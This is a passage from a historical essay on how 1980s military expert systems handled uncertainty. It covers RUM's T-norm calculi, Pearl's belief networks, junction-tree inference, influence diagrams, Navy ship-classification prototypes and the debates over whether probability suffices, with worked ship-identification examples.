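RUM ran on top of KEE, a commercial development tool, and was too slow for this. The group wrote RUMrunner, which translated a finished set of rules into compact data structures that no longer needed KEE. Some functions ran more than 200 times faster. RUMrunner also measured in advance how long each rule took. Given a deadline, it chose the largest set of relevant lines of reasoning that it could finish in time.

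Part of RUM's speed came from restrictions on its rules. Rules could not form loops, because most T-norms would shrink the certainties on every pass until they reached zero. A conclusion could not contain an OR, so RUM had no direct way to conclude "warship or trawler", the kind of statement that had attracted Dillard and Cleckner to belief functions. With these limits, the time needed to update the certainties grew only in proportion to the size of the rule network, except when the program had to resolve a conflict. *Uncertainty and Incompleteness* (Bonissone, Cyrluk and colleagues, 1989) describes a successor, PRIMO, which added default assumptions that the program could withdraw later.

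The first application was the Pilot's Associate, DARPA's program for an artificial assistant in fighter cockpits. General Electric and Lockheed Georgia used RUM, with about 200 rule templates in total, for two parts of its situation assessment module. One part identified the class and type of enemy aircraft. The other estimated each aircraft's value as a target from its importance, its capability, its intent and the opportunity to attack it. A similar system for submarine commanders had about 300 templates after three months of work, and estimated whether another vessel had detected the submarine and what that vessel intended to do.

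Testing had also become more systematic. LOTTA stored the true state of every simulated vessel or aircraft, so engineers could compare RUM's conclusions with the truth and look for the rules responsible for any error. They then corrected the rules, adjusted their strengths or changed the calculus. This was a good way to find mistakes, but it couldn't show how accurate the finished program was, because the engineers had tuned it on the same scenarios they used to check it. Bonissone reported no results on new scenarios. The tuning also changed what the choice of calculus meant. An engineer who switched from T2 to T3 because it gave the right answer learned something about that scenario, but not necessarily about how the evidence was related.

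### Can the parts determine the whole?

All of RUM's calculi are truth-functional, meaning that they compute the certainty of "A and B" from the certainties of A and B alone. The objection is that no such method can be right in general for probabilities. Suppose a contact has a 0.5 probability of being a warship, and so a 0.5 probability of not being one. The probability of "warship and not a warship" has to be 0, and the probability of "warship and warship" has to be 0.5. The inputs are 0.5 and 0.5 both times, so no formula that uses only those two numbers can give both answers. T1 gets the first right, T3 the second, and T2 neither.

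Alan Bundy of the University of Edinburgh made the general point in *Incidence Calculus* that the probability of "A and B" depends on the correlation between them as well as their separate probabilities. Bundy let the correlation range from −1 to 1. *Correlated Boolean Operators for Uncertainty Logic* (2022) points out that this range is slightly too wide, because some correlations are impossible for given probabilities and would produce a negative result. With probabilities of 0.8 and 0.7, the correlation can only lie between about −0.33, which gives T1's answer, and 0.76, which gives T3's.

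The objection does not apply to fuzzy membership. *Can We Enforce Full Compositionality in Uncertainty Calculi?* (Dubois and Prade, 1994) distinguishes degrees of truth, which belong to vague statements such as "the contact is fast", from degrees of uncertainty about statements that are either true or false. Degrees of truth can be truth-functional. An engineer can define "fast and close" as the smaller of the two memberships, and no fact about the ship could prove the definition wrong. Degrees of uncertainty cannot be truth-functional for AND, OR and NOT together. RUM's intervals for "merchant ship" and "submarine" are degrees of uncertainty, so the objection applies to them even though RUM shares its formulas with fuzzy logic.

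Bonissone replied that the choice of calculus supplies the missing information. In a paper for a 1986 DARPA meeting, printed in Baumann's *Expert Systems Workshop* (1986), Bonissone objected to methods that assume independence everywhere. In *RUM*, Bonissone, Gans and Decker (1987) proposed replacing these global assumptions with local knowledge about each context. An engineer who knows that one condition nearly always accompanies another can choose T3 for that rule and T2 elsewhere. This is a substantive answer, and it improves on MYCIN, which used the minimum everywhere.

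This was only partly true of RUM as built. The engineer chose the T-conorm for combining rules according to their correlation, but chose the T-norm for AND according to attitude to risk, and the objection is strongest for AND. For the submarine rules, Bonissone chose T3 to get the smallest interval, which is a preference about the output and carries no information about the evidence. The result can also overstate what is known. If 0.8 and 0.7 are the lowest probabilities the evidence allows for two conditions, the lowest probability that both hold is 0.5, but RUM's default gives 0.7. Bonissone and Decker had written that T1 suits lower bounds and T3 upper bounds, but RUM applied one T-norm to both. Letting caution change the estimate is also odd, because a commander's attitude to risk should affect how sure one must be before firing but has no bearing on whether the contact is a warship.

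A deeper problem is that the correct formula for the same two conditions can change as evidence arrives. In the ship example, 128 of 1,000 contacts produce both reports. Multiplying and taking the minimum both give the wrong number, as do RUM's other three calculi, which give 0, 9 and 176. Yet once the program knows that the contact is a warship, multiplying (T2) is exactly right. An engineer who fixes the calculus when writing the rule has to choose without knowing which situation will apply. The problem is worse for a rule with three conditions, because one T-norm has to cover three pairs that may each be related differently.

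Bundy proposed storing a set of cases for each statement instead of a number. The program keeps a string of, say, 100 bits, one for each possible situation, and marks those where the statement is true. The string for "A and B" has a mark wherever the strings for A and B both do, so nobody has to guess the overlap. Somebody still has to fill in the strings, and Bundy conceded that only experiments could show whether people would find this easier than giving numbers.

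RUM's formulas were at least quick, which matters in a cockpit. How much their errors matter depends on how the result is used. Bundy noted that for some purposes a program only has to rank the possibilities, and RUM ranked the merchant ship far ahead of the submarine. For others, the number itself has to be accurate, as when a surgeon decides whether a diagnosis is certain enough to justify a dangerous operation. An officer deciding whether to fire on a contact also needs an accurate number, but could not have known how often RUM's identification of a vessel would be correct when its lower bound was 0.69.

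## Belief networks and influence diagrams

RUM's engineers had to pick a formula for each rule because the program had no record of how its statements depended on one another. A belief network stores that record as a graph. Each node is a variable, such as a ship's type, and an arrow from one node to another means the first directly influences the second. The nodes that point to a node are its parents. Each node has a table that gives the probability of each of its values for every combination of its parents' values. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, set out the method in *Fusion, Propagation, and Structuring in Belief Networks* (Pearl, 1986), which built on his 1983 work with Jin Kim.

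### What a missing link asserts

For the ship contact, one arrow runs from the type of ship to report A (the radar emission) and another to report B (the course outside the merchant lanes). The absence of an arrow between the two reports represents the assumption that they are conditionally independent given the type of ship.

Probability theory allows any joint distribution to be written as a chain, in which each variable depends on all the variables before it:

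P(type, A, B) = P(type) × P(A | type) × P(B | type, A)

The missing arrow removes A from the last factor. In general, the probability of any combination of values is the product of the probabilities of each node's value given its parents' values. A single table covering every combination of 25 yes-or-no variables would need more than 33 million probabilities, but if no node has more than three parents, the network needs at most 200.

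The product is also always a single valid distribution, whatever the numbers are, so an expert can fill in the tables one at a time. PROSPECTOR needed its bent line because experts gave four numbers for a rule when three determine the fourth. A belief network needs only the prior probability of a warship and the probabilities of the emission with and without one, and calculates the prior probability of the emission from these.

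Pearl argued that people find it easier to judge whether two things are related than to put a number on the relation. A belief network preserves the expert's judgments about what depends on what, even if the numbers are chosen carelessly.

The arrows can run in any direction that avoids a cycle, but a poor choice adds arrows. If an engineer started with the two reports and added the type of ship last, the network would need an arrow between the reports, because report A raises the probability of report B from 0.28 to 0.4. Pearl observed that arrows from causes to effects usually give the simplest graph, and thought this was why people tend to agree on the graph's shape.

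### Two reports from one aircraft

Suppose one patrol aircraft sends both reports, and a friendly warship is operating nearby. In one case in five, the crew mistakes the friendly ship for the contact, so both reports describe the wrong vessel. The network gains a fourth node, which represents whether the crew is watching the right ship and has arrows to both reports.

| Situation | Probability of report A | Probability of report B |
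|---|---|---|
| Right ship, and it is a warship | 0.85 | 0.6 |
| Right ship, and it is a merchant ship | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Wrong ship | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Averaged over the crew's mistakes, the probabilities of the reports are unchanged. Report A has probability 0.8 if the ship is a warship and 0.2 if it is a merchant ship, and report B has probabilities 0.6 and 0.2. An engineer who checked the reports one at a time would find the old likelihood ratios of 4 and 3, multiply them to get 12, and conclude that the probability of a warship was 0.75.

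Counting 1,000 contacts gives a lower figure. The crew watches the right ship in 800 cases, and both reports then arrive for 81.6 warships and 6.4 merchant ships. In the other 200 cases, both reports arrive 36 percent of the time whatever the contact is, which adds 14.4 warships and 57.6 merchant ships. The totals are 96 warships and 64 merchant ships, so the probability of a warship is 0.6. The two reports together have a likelihood ratio of 6, half the 12 obtained by multiplying their separate ratios. Report A alone multiplies the odds of a warship by 4, and report B then multiplies them by only 1.5.

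In the network, the two reports also raise the probability that the crew was watching the wrong ship from 0.2 to 0.45, because the crew made that mistake in 72 of the 160 cases that produce both reports. The probability of a warship rises to 0.93 if a radio check confirms that the crew was watching the right ship, and falls back to 0.2 if the check reveals a mistake.

The type of the contact and the crew's mistake are independent until a report arrives. They then become competing explanations for the report, so evidence for one makes the other less likely. In Pearl's example, a man's neighbor tells him that his burglar alarm is ringing. On the drive home he hears that there has been an earthquake, which could have set off the alarm, and he worries less about a burglary. Henrion and colleagues wrote that rules handle this kind of inference awkwardly and cannot handle it in general.

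A belief network accounts for a common source only if the engineer includes it. If the engineer leaves out the node for the crew, the network multiplies 4 by 3, as PROSPECTOR would. Its advantage is that a reader can see that an arrow is missing and question the omission.

### Passing support between neighbors

Counting every combination of values soon becomes impractical. Pearl and Kim's method avoids this by letting each node exchange short lists of numbers with its neighbors. A node keeps two lists, with one number for each of its possible values:

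- Causal support is the probability of each value given the evidence that reaches the node through its parents.
- Diagnostic support is the probability of the evidence below the node, given each value.

The node's belief is found by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and rescaling the result to add up to 1. For example, a contact may be a warship, a trawler or a tanker, with prior probabilities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. Warships emit the radar signal with probability 0.8 and trawlers with probability 0.4, while tankers never emit it. An operator thinks the signal is present, and is three times as likely to say so when it is present as when it is absent.

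1. The operator's report gives the emission node diagnostic support of 3 for "present" and 1 for "absent".
2. The emission node multiplies this by its table and passes the result up to the ship node. For a warship it is 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.6, for a trawler 1.8 and for a tanker 1.
3. The ship node multiplies by the priors and rescales, which gives 0.32 for a warship, 0.44 for a trawler and 0.24 for a tanker.
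4. A second report shows that the contact is outside the merchant lanes, which has probability 0.6 for a warship, 0.4 for a trawler and 0 for a tanker. The ship node multiplies again and gets 0.52, 0.48 and 0.
5. The ship node passes causal support back down to the emission node, and the probability that the signal is really present rises from 0.59 to 0.80.

The report about the lanes therefore makes the operator's doubtful identification more credible, although it contains no information about radar. Rules that run only from evidence to conclusions cannot do this. The example also uses three mutually exclusive ship types, which certainty factors and PROSPECTOR's odds could not handle.

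In step 5, the ship node sends the emission node only the priors combined with the evidence about the lanes. Its belief of 0.52 for a warship already includes the operator's report, so if it sent that full belief, the emission node would count the report twice and the probability of the signal would be 0.82. Pearl warned specifically against this double counting. Keeping the two kinds of support separate prevents it and also stops messages from going round in circles. Each new piece of evidence spreads through the network once, in time proportional to the longest path if every node has its own processor.

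### Networks with loops

Pearl's proof covers networks with at most one path between any two nodes. The network for the patrol aircraft breaks this condition because two paths connect the type of ship and the crew's mistake, one through report A and one through report B. Pearl warned that messages could circulate around such a loop indefinitely without converging on the right answer.

One way to remove a loop is to merge nodes, for example by combining the type of ship and the state of the crew into a single variable with four values. Pearl thought this worked well for small loops but became unwieldy beyond three or four variables, because the tables grow quickly and the merged variable is hard to interpret.

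A second remedy, conditioning, is to assume a value for one variable, run the message-passing method, and repeat for each of its other values. For the patrol aircraft, the probability of a warship is 0.93 if the crew has the right ship and 0.2 if not. Weighting these by the probabilities of the two cases, 0.55 and 0.45, gives 0.6, the same answer as counting. A network that needs ten yes-or-no assumptions to cut all its loops would take 1,024 runs, so it matters which variables the program chooses. Suermondt and Cooper, in *Probabilistic Inference in Multiply Connected Belief Networks Using Loop Cutsets*, proved that finding the best set is intractable in general, and gave a quick method for finding a small one.

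Steffen Lauritzen and David Spiegelhalter published the most influential exact method in *Local Computations with Probabilities on Graphical Structures* (Lauritzen and Spiegelhalter, 1988). It has four steps:

1. Link any two nodes that share a child, which they called "marrying" the parents, and drop the arrowheads.
2. Add links until every loop of four or more nodes has a shortcut across it.
3. Divide the graph into cliques, groups of nodes that are all linked to one another.
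4. Pass tables of numbers between neighboring cliques.

For the patrol aircraft, step 1 links the type of ship to the state of the crew. This leaves two cliques, each containing those two variables and one of the reports. The clique with report A passes on four numbers, and the clique with report B multiplies each by the probability of report B:

| Contact and crew | After report A | After report B |
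|---|---|---|
| Warship, right ship | 0.136 | 0.0816 |
| Warship, wrong ship | 0.024 | 0.0144 |
| Merchant ship, right ship | 0.064 | 0.0064 |
| Merchant ship, wrong ship | 0.096 | 0.0576 |

The two warship rows in the last column add up to 0.096 out of 0.16, which is again 0.6. The amount of computation depends on the size of the largest clique rather than the size of the whole network. A clique of three yes-or-no variables has a table of eight entries, while one of ten four-valued variables has more than a million.

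The method was therefore practical only if real problems had small cliques. Lauritzen and Spiegelhalter's example was MUNIN, a network for diagnosing nerve and muscle disorders. Henrion and colleagues reported that the HUGIN program could perform a diagnosis on the full MUNIN network, which had about 1,000 nodes with up to seven values each, in under five seconds. This was strong evidence against the view that exact probability calculations were too slow for a large expert system.

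Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in belief networks is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody had found a fast general method. His proof turns a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle is to decide whether any assignment of true and false to a set of statements satisfies a list of conditions. The network has a node for each statement, which is true with probability one half, a node for each condition, and a last node that is true only if all the conditions hold. The last node's probability of being true is above zero exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so a method that was fast on every belief network would also solve every such puzzle quickly. Engineers could still build fast networks, but they had to limit the loops in them.

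Statisticians raised a different concern when Lauritzen and Spiegelhalter presented their work to the Royal Statistical Society. In the published *Discussion of the Paper by Lauritzen and Spiegelhalter*, Frank Critchley of the University of Warwick counted 1,161 independent numbers in a version of MUNIN that covered one muscle and had only 25 nodes. Larger networks might need a hundred thousand or a million. Critchley doubted that anyone could supply so many accurately, and feared that a naive user would not question a figure like 0.78653 on a screen. His warning is fair for military systems because they seldom had data to correct the experts' estimates.

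### Decision analysis and the defense agencies

The idea of a network of uncertain events appeared in military work before it reached artificial intelligence. Clinton Kelly and Scott Barclay's "A General Bayesian Model for Hierarchical Inference" (1973) addressed problems in which a long chain of uncertain events connects an analyst's observations to the question the analyst wants to answer. David Schum (1973), commenting in the same journal, wrote that their model showed how complex the dependencies among events in such chains could be.

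Kelly and Barclay worked for Decisions and Designs, a firm in McLean, Virginia. The firm had a $123,455 contract with the Office of Naval Research for *Decision Theory Research* from October 1972 to December 1973. By 1976 DARPA was funding a wider Advanced Decision Technology Program. A progress report by Decisions and Designs lists Kelly, Howard Raiffa at Harvard, Ronald Howard at Stanford and Ward Edwards at the University of Southern California among the main participants. Their field was decision analysis, which uses probabilities and stated preferences to compare possible actions.

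According to *Comment on Influence Diagram Retrospective*, analysts first used influence diagrams in 1973 to model political conflicts in the Persian Gulf and to estimate the value of the Defense Intelligence Agency's information. A decision tree would have been too large because it needs a separate branch for every sequence of events. The analysts also found that the diagrams helped them talk to experts and policy makers.

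An influence diagram adds rectangles to a belief network to represent decisions, and a diamond to represent the value of the outcome. An arrow into a decision shows what the decision maker will know when making it. In the ship example, an officer must decide whether to send a helicopter to inspect the contact. Suppose that a flight carries a loss of 10 units and that failing to inspect a warship carries a loss of 20. If the probability of a warship is 0.6, not sending the helicopter has an expected loss of 12, which is more than the loss from a flight, so the officer should send it.

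The officer could first radio the aircraft to check that the crew has the right ship. There is a 0.55 probability that it does, in which case the probability of a warship rises to 0.93 and the officer sends the helicopter, at a cost of 10. There is a 0.45 probability that it does not, in which case the probability of a warship falls to 0.2 and the helicopter stays, at an average cost of 4. The expected cost with the check is 0.55 × 10 + 0.45 × 4 = 7.3, compared with 10 without it, so the check is worth up to 2.7 units. A check that could not change the officer's decision would be worth nothing, even if it changed the probability a great deal.

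Despite this head start, artificial intelligence researchers mostly worked with belief networks. Pearl later wrote in *Influence Diagrams—Historical and Personal Perspectives* that this was because the original influence diagrams lacked a formal account of how to build them, which independencies they expressed and how to compute with them efficiently.

### The Navy's ship classifier

The Naval Research Laboratory gave belief networks an early practical trial in identifying ships from images, a problem it had already tackled with PROSPECTOR's method. Booker and Hota asked an expert analyst to choose ten classes of warship that look alike in images, including the Soviet *Sverdlov* class of cruisers. A class is a group of ships built to the same design. The analyst described each class's features and gave each feature a weight from 0 to 10 for how reliably it would show in an image. From above,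 the stern of a *Virginia*-class ship should always look square, so square got a 10. The stern of a *Sverdlov*-class ship should always look tapered but might occasionally look square, so tapered got a 10 and square got a 1.

The prototype had a separate set of true-or-false propositions for each class, one for images from the side and one for images from above. Together the sets contained 598 propositions, over 1,000 links and 2,726 probabilities. A human operator looked at the image and told the program which features were present, and the program asked further questions in order of merit.

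Booker and Hota tested the program on 101 photographs of sensor data, chosen for the mediocre quality typical of working systems. It ranked the correct class first in 85 of them, including 39 of the 52 views from above and 46 of the 49 side views. In the other three side views, it ranked the correct class second. Random guessing among the ten classes would have been right about ten times. Navy experts judged the results excellent given the quality of the images. The test did not include a human analyst working on the same images without the program, so it does not show how much the program helped the operator.

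The prototype was difficult to maintain. Its links stored the probability of a conclusion given the evidence, which changes with the mix of ships, and that mix differed between patrol areas. Because its 2,726 numbers were related, every refinement by the analyst required recalculation, and the team had to build a spreadsheet to keep up. Its true-or-false propositions also could not express that a ship belongs to exactly one class.

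Booker and Hota rebuilt the part for views from above as a belief network with Pearl and Kim's method.

| Views from above | PROSPECTOR version | Pearl-Kim version |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes | 181 | 36 |
| Links | 297 | 35 |
| Correct class ranked first, of 52 images | 39 | 39 |

The two versions were right on the same 39 images and gave the correct class a different rank on only four. Booker and Hota attributed the tie to two features of the PROSPECTOR version. Its probabilities were consistent, because the team had calculated them from known numbers of ships, and its network was really a tree. Under those conditions PROSPECTOR's method obeys the laws of probability, so both programs were doing nearly the same calculation.

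The comparison therefore provides little evidence about which method is more accurate when experts' numbers conflict or evidence has a common source, but better evidence about how easy each is to maintain. One variable with several values replaced a group of true-or-false propositions, which made the network much smaller. Its links ran from cause to effect, so the numbers no longer depended on the size of each class, and the team could discard the spreadsheet.

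Rebuilding the program also showed that the order in which it handles messages affects its speed but not its answer. On a test network of 24 nodes with eight pieces of evidence, handling the newest message first took 195 updates. Handling the oldest first took 108, and removing duplicate requests cut the number to 71.

### From ten classes to hundreds

The laboratory turned this work into a general tool, which Booker, Hota and Ramsey describe in *BaRT* (Bayesian Reasoning Tool). They blamed the problems of earlier expert systems on the assumption that builders could write logical rules first and add uncertainty later. A logical rule stays valid whatever other information the program has, but a rule about evidence may not, as with the two reports from one aircraft.

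BaRT helped an engineer fill in one node's table at a time, and offered standard patterns to reduce the work. One pattern, the "noisy-OR", applied to an effect with several independent possible causes. If a lit porthole would produce a visible light with probability 0.5 and an open hatch with probability 0.1, the two together produce a visible light with probability 1 − 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.55. With ten such causes, the engineer supplies ten numbers instead of 1,024. BaRT found loops in the network and removed them by merging nodes. It also solved influence diagrams, handled hierarchies of classes and subclasses, and had a version for parallel computers. The laboratory used early versions for the ship images and for a system that analyzed intelligence reports.

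Booker and colleagues designed BaRT partly in response to researchers who thought exact numbers mattered less than a good search strategy. One rival tool, CSRL, confirmed a broad category before examining narrower ones and rated confidence on a rough verbal scale. Booker and colleagues replied that naval observers have little control over which evidence arrives or when, so a program must be able to switch from one hypothesis to another.

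The next obstacle was the number of ship types. Musman and Chang (1993), in *A Study of Scaling Issues in Bayesian Belief Networks for Ship Classification*, counted more than 640 classes of combat ship and over 10,000 types of commercial and auxiliary vessel, whereas earlier studies had compared only 10 to 12 types. A single network for all the combat ships would repeat the same structure for each class, since every class has a superstructure and masts, and adding a class would mean adding all its links.

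Musman and Chang divided the problem into levels, from broad categories down to individual classes, with separate networks for each level. They also used a single small network for all ships. The program ran it once per class, each time entering the differences between the observed features and the database's description of that class. Adding a class then required only a new database entry. The small network compared two hypotheses, "this class" and "something else", so the program could report that no known class fitted, which partly addressed the problem of unlisted ships.

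A single feature can make a belief network unmanageable, as with counting a ship's portholes at night. Only some portholes are lit, so the first light an observer sees may be the ship's first, second or third porthole, and an open deck hatch can look like another. There are 23 ways to explain the observations with three portholes and one possible false light, and 846 with six portholes and two false lights. Musman and Chang's alternative was to consider the lights one at a time and track only which explanations were still allowed, which cut the 846 possibilities to 16 at each node.

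To use the smaller network, Musman and Chang had to compare the single best explanations of the evidence instead of total probabilities, because only the best explanation comes out the same as in the full network. In their example, an observer sees a light 30 percent of the way along a ship. One class has portholes at 20 and 40 percent, another has one at 40 percent, and a third has none close enough. The first class is twice as probable as the second, because either of its portholes could be the source, but comparing best explanations makes the two equal. Musman and Chang accepted that the two-to-one answer was correct, but said that analysts often expected the classes to be equal. An officer could use the resulting ranking, but could not read its numbers as probabilities.

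Their prototype used about 15 features to classify over 200 types of ship from images without a human operator. They published no accuracy rate. The program that extracted features from the images made different mistakes from the human interpreters on whom they had based the probabilities, and 15 features were usually too few to identify a class with certainty. They reported two encouraging incidents. In one, the prototype disagreed with the logbook, and the logbook turned out to be wrong. In the other, the prototype chose the right class but the match was worse than expected for the image quality, and the team found that the ship had lost one of its masts. These incidents don't establish the prototype's accuracy, but the second shows the practical use of the "something else" hypothesis.

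### Military units in radar images

Unlike a ship classifier, which has one object to identify, an analyst of battlefield radar images has to identify an unknown number of objects, arranged in units that may overlap. Tod Levitt of Advanced Decision Systems, a California company, worked on this problem for DARPA and the Army, and Ward Edwards worked on the project's design. Levitt described the approach in *Bayesian Inference for Radar Imagery Based Surveillance* and named Kelly and Barclay's model, influence diagrams and Pearl's networks as closely related methods.

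The program stored models of army organization, in which vehicles form companies, companies form battalions, and battalions form regiments and divisions. It started from possible vehicles in the image, looked for groups whose spacing matched a company, and combined companies into battalions in the same way. At each level, the probability of a unit depended on the evidence for its parts, how well their positions fit a known formation, and whether the terrain suited them.

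Some of the assumptions that made this calculation manageable are questionable. Levitt assumed that if a battalion is present, all its companies are present too. Yet Levitt noted that images show only part of a force, that detection programs miss vehicles, and that forces do not always follow doctrine. A battalion that had lost a company would not fit the assumption.

Conflicts were harder to handle. The same six vehicles might fit into two different companies but cannot belong to both. Resolving every conflict exactly means listing all the consistent sets of units, and the number of sets can grow exponentially. Levitt's shortcut was to assign the disputed vehicles to only one of the companies, estimate the probability k that both companies were still real, and calculate (1 − k) / k. If k is 0.95, the result is about 0.05, and the program can ignore the conflict and pass the evidence about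 vehicles straight up to the battalion. If k is 0.5, the result is 1, and the program has to resolve the conflict. Levitt called the design partial and had not yet settled on a threshold for ignoring conflicts.

A later paper on the same project, *Utility-Based Control for Computer Vision* (Levitt, Binford and colleagues), describes a working version, part of a radar surveillance system called ADRIES. The program built its belief network as it went along, adding a node whenever it found evidence for a new unit, and used Pearl's method to update the probabilities. Since examining a large image could take minutes, it also had to choose which analysis to run next. Levitt and colleagues treated this as a decision in an influence diagram. They defined the value of an action as:

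value = sum over possible larger units of |change in the unit's probability| × importance of the unit

Suppose a task force has an importance of 0.8, and a battalion and "other" have 0.1 each. If checking the terrain would move the probabilities of these three possibilities from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the check has a value of 0.16 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.18. The program then looked for the set of actions with the highest total value that could be completed in the available processing time. Like BATTLE's merit, this formula ignores whether the result would change what a commander does, which an influence diagram can take into account.

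In the published example, the program searched a region for a brigade of the "evil empire of Mordor", whose forces included catapult batteries. It took five steps:

1. It grouped possible vehicles into company-sized units and compared them with more detailed models, which suggested a team, a headquarters and a catapult battery.
2. It checked the terrain and used high-resolution sensors to classify the units.
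3. It searched for combinations of these units and found a possible task force and a possible catapult battalion.
4. It combined them into two competing hypotheses about the location of a brigade.
5. It checked the terrain under both.

The program concluded that a brigade was present with probability 0.99 and chose the more probable of the two locations. It sensibly postponed the resource-intensive sensor analysis until it had a few units worth examining. Levitt and colleagues reported only this search and did not say how often the program found brigades that were not there.

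## Whether probability is enough

Fast methods for belief networks weakened the practical case against probability, but they left open whether it was the right way to represent an expert's doubt. Statisticians, computer scientists and engineers argued about that question between 1984 and 1988. The British statistician Dennis Lindley took the most uncompromising position. In *The Probability Approach to the Treatment of Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence* (1987), he claimed that probability is the only satisfactory description of uncertainty, and issued the challenge that anything the rival methods could do, probability could do better.

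### The meetings of 1984 and 1985

Lindley made this case at a 1984 conference at George Washington University. Shafer and David Spiegelhalter, a medical statistician from Cambridge, also gave papers there, and the journal *Statistical Science* published all three in February 1987.

Artificial intelligence researchers began their own series of meetings on uncertainty. Kanal and Lemmer (1986), in *Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence*, trace the series to a panel discussion at the 1984 annual conference of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence in Austin, Texas. The panelists disagreed so widely that John Lemmer, with help from Peter Cheeseman, organized a workshop in Los Angeles the next year. *1st UAI 1985*, an entry in the online bibliography dblp, dates the workshop to July 10–12. *Funny AI history fact* (2007), a blog post, quotes the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff,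 who remembered a vote in about 1984 that probability was irrelevant to artificial intelligence, followed by a protest group that started the workshop. Kanal and Lemmer wrote much closer to the events and mention no vote, so the story is doubtful.

Their preface names no sponsor, but the list of contributors shows how close the subject was to defense work. Of the 50 people listed, 12 worked at Navy laboratories or defense contractors, with three at the laboratories, five at McDonnell Douglas, three at Advanced Decision Systems and one at TRW. This count leaves out people elsewhere with military contracts, such as Bonissone and Decker at General Electric. Some of the 50 may not have attended the workshop, since the editors added papers afterward. Military money also supported critics of probability. An Air Force grant paid for Shafer to spend June 1985 with Garvey's group at SRI, and DARPA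 had supported Doyle's (1983) work on reasoning from explicit assumptions.

Kanal and Lemmer were surprised by how many of their contributors favored probability, which many in the field had thought inadequate only a few years before. The argument continued in *Responses to "An AI view of the treatment of uncertainty"*, where Clark, Baldwin and colleagues published ten researchers' replies to Saffiotti's survey, including those of Lemmer, Spiegelhalter, Lotfi Zadeh and Paul Cohen of the University of Massachusetts.

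### Bets, penalties and axioms

Lindley relied on proofs that a person's degrees of belief must follow the rules of probability. Lindley (1990) credited the first proof to the philosopher Frank Ramsey and the simplest to the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti.

One version of the argument for probability treats a degree of belief as a price. An officer who believes "frigate" to degree 0.4 should be willing to buy or sell, for 0.4 units, a ticket that pays 1 unit if the contact is a frigate. MYCIN's OR rule gives "frigate or destroyer" 0.4 when "frigate" and "destroyer" have 0.4 each. If these were the officer's prices, an opponent could sell the officer the two single tickets for 0.8 and buy the combined ticket for 0.4. Whatever the contact turns out to be, the payments on the tickets cancel, and the officer loses 0.4. The opponent can't do this if the combined ticket costs 0.8, as probability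 theory requires.

A second version of the argument uses penalties. Suppose an officer gives a number for each possibility, and the penalty for each number is the square of its distance from the truth, which is 1 for the possibility that holds and 0 for the other. When the radio operator and the aircraft crew disagreed, Dempster's rule gave "warship" a support of 0.43 and "merchant ship" 0.29. Treated as forecasts, these numbers have a total penalty of 0.41 if the contact is a warship and 0.69 if it is a merchant ship. The numbers 0.57 and 0.43, which add up to 1, have lower penalties of 0.37 and 0.65. For any pair that does not add up to 1, some other pair has a lower penalty in both cases.

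The betting version assumes that the officer has one price for both buying and selling, which a supporter of belief functions can reject. The officer might pay at most 0.43 for a ticket on "warship", its support, and sell one for no less than 0.71, its plausibility. For "merchant ship" the two prices are 0.29 and 0.57. An opponent who sells the officer both tickets receives at most 0.72 and pays out 1, and one who buys both pays at least 1.28 and receives 1. Nobody can exploit these prices, although neither set is a probability distribution. Walley (1996) later built a general theory on this idea, with belief functions as a special case. Walley also found that the rival theories use very different rules for revising beliefs, so showing that one set of prices is safe does not justify Dempster's rule.

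The penalty version has a similar gap, because a support measures how much has been established and is not a forecast. Philippe Smets of the Free University of Brussels, in the replies that Clark and colleagues published, accepted that bets must follow probability but denied that beliefs must. On his account, a person holds beliefs as masses and turns them into probabilities only when a decision is due, by dividing each mass equally among the possibilities in its set. For the operator and the crew, this adds half of the uncommitted 0.29 to each side and gives 0.57 and 0.43, the same numbers that did better on the penalty. An officer who would send the helicopter at any probability above one half can then decide.

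Cheeseman (1985), in *In Defense of Probability*, used a third proof, by the physicist Richard Cox, which needs no bets. It starts from requirements that sound harmless:

- A real number can represent the plausibility of a statement.
- The ends of the scale agree with logic.
- When a statement becomes slightly more plausible, its negation becomes slightly less so.
- The order in which one considers the evidence does not matter.
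- One uses all the available evidence.
- Equivalent problems get the same answer.

Cheeseman wrote that any scheme that satisfies these requirements is equivalent to probability theory. Heckerman's proof about certainty factors was similar in form and outcome. But Shafer rejected the first and third requirements, since belief functions use two numbers and can raise the support for a claim without lowering the support for its negation. Cox also needed the premise, missing from Cheeseman's list, that the plausibility of "A and B" depends on the plausibility of A and the plausibility of B *once A is known*. RUM used the separate certainties of A and B instead.

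The proofs are therefore strong arguments against methods that give each statement a single number and read it as a degree of belief, including MYCIN as most people used it, but much weaker arguments against someone who declines to give a single number.

### Numbers for what nobody has measured

Cheeseman, who also worked at SRI, blamed most objections to probability on the habit of treating it as a frequency. Under the frequency definition, a navy that had met one ship of a new class and seen it emit a particular signal would have to be certain that the next ship of that class would emit it too. Treating probability as a degree of belief avoids this absurdity, and two officers with different information can properly assign different probabilities.

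That reply leaves open what number to use when there is hardly any information. Cheeseman proposed spreading the probability evenly. Somebody who is told that a die is loaded, but not which face it favors, should give each face a probability of one sixth, as for a fair die. Later throws will change the probabilities for the loaded die but not for the fair one. Critics complained that assigning equal probabilities implies more knowledge than one has, and Cheeseman replied that they had never pointed to a bad consequence of doing so.

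In the ship example, "warship" and "merchant ship" each start with a probability of one half, and reports A and B raise the probability of a warship to 0.92. Suppose the engineer splits "merchant ship" into tankers and freighters, which produce the reports equally often. Each of the three types now starts at one third, and the same reports give a warship a probability of 0.86, although only the list of types has changed.

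Cheeseman knew this objection and thought it disappeared when the possibilities on the list were real things in the world. His example was a ship somewhere in the Atlantic. With no other information, equal areas should have equal probability, so a wide band of ocean near the equator is more likely to contain the ship than a narrow band farther north. If the ship is then ordered to some latitude, and the listener cannot make out which, the bands become equally likely, and a square mile in the narrow band is more likely to contain the ship than one in the wide band. This works well for position, which can be divided into equal areas, but ship types have no such units. Tankers and freighters are both real, and so are the more than 640 classes of combat ship that Musman and Chang counted. Cheeseman conceded that in complex cases there is no substitute for analyzing each problem carefully. He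 added, correctly, that the starting probabilities matter little after extensive evidence, but a patrol with two reports does not have that much.

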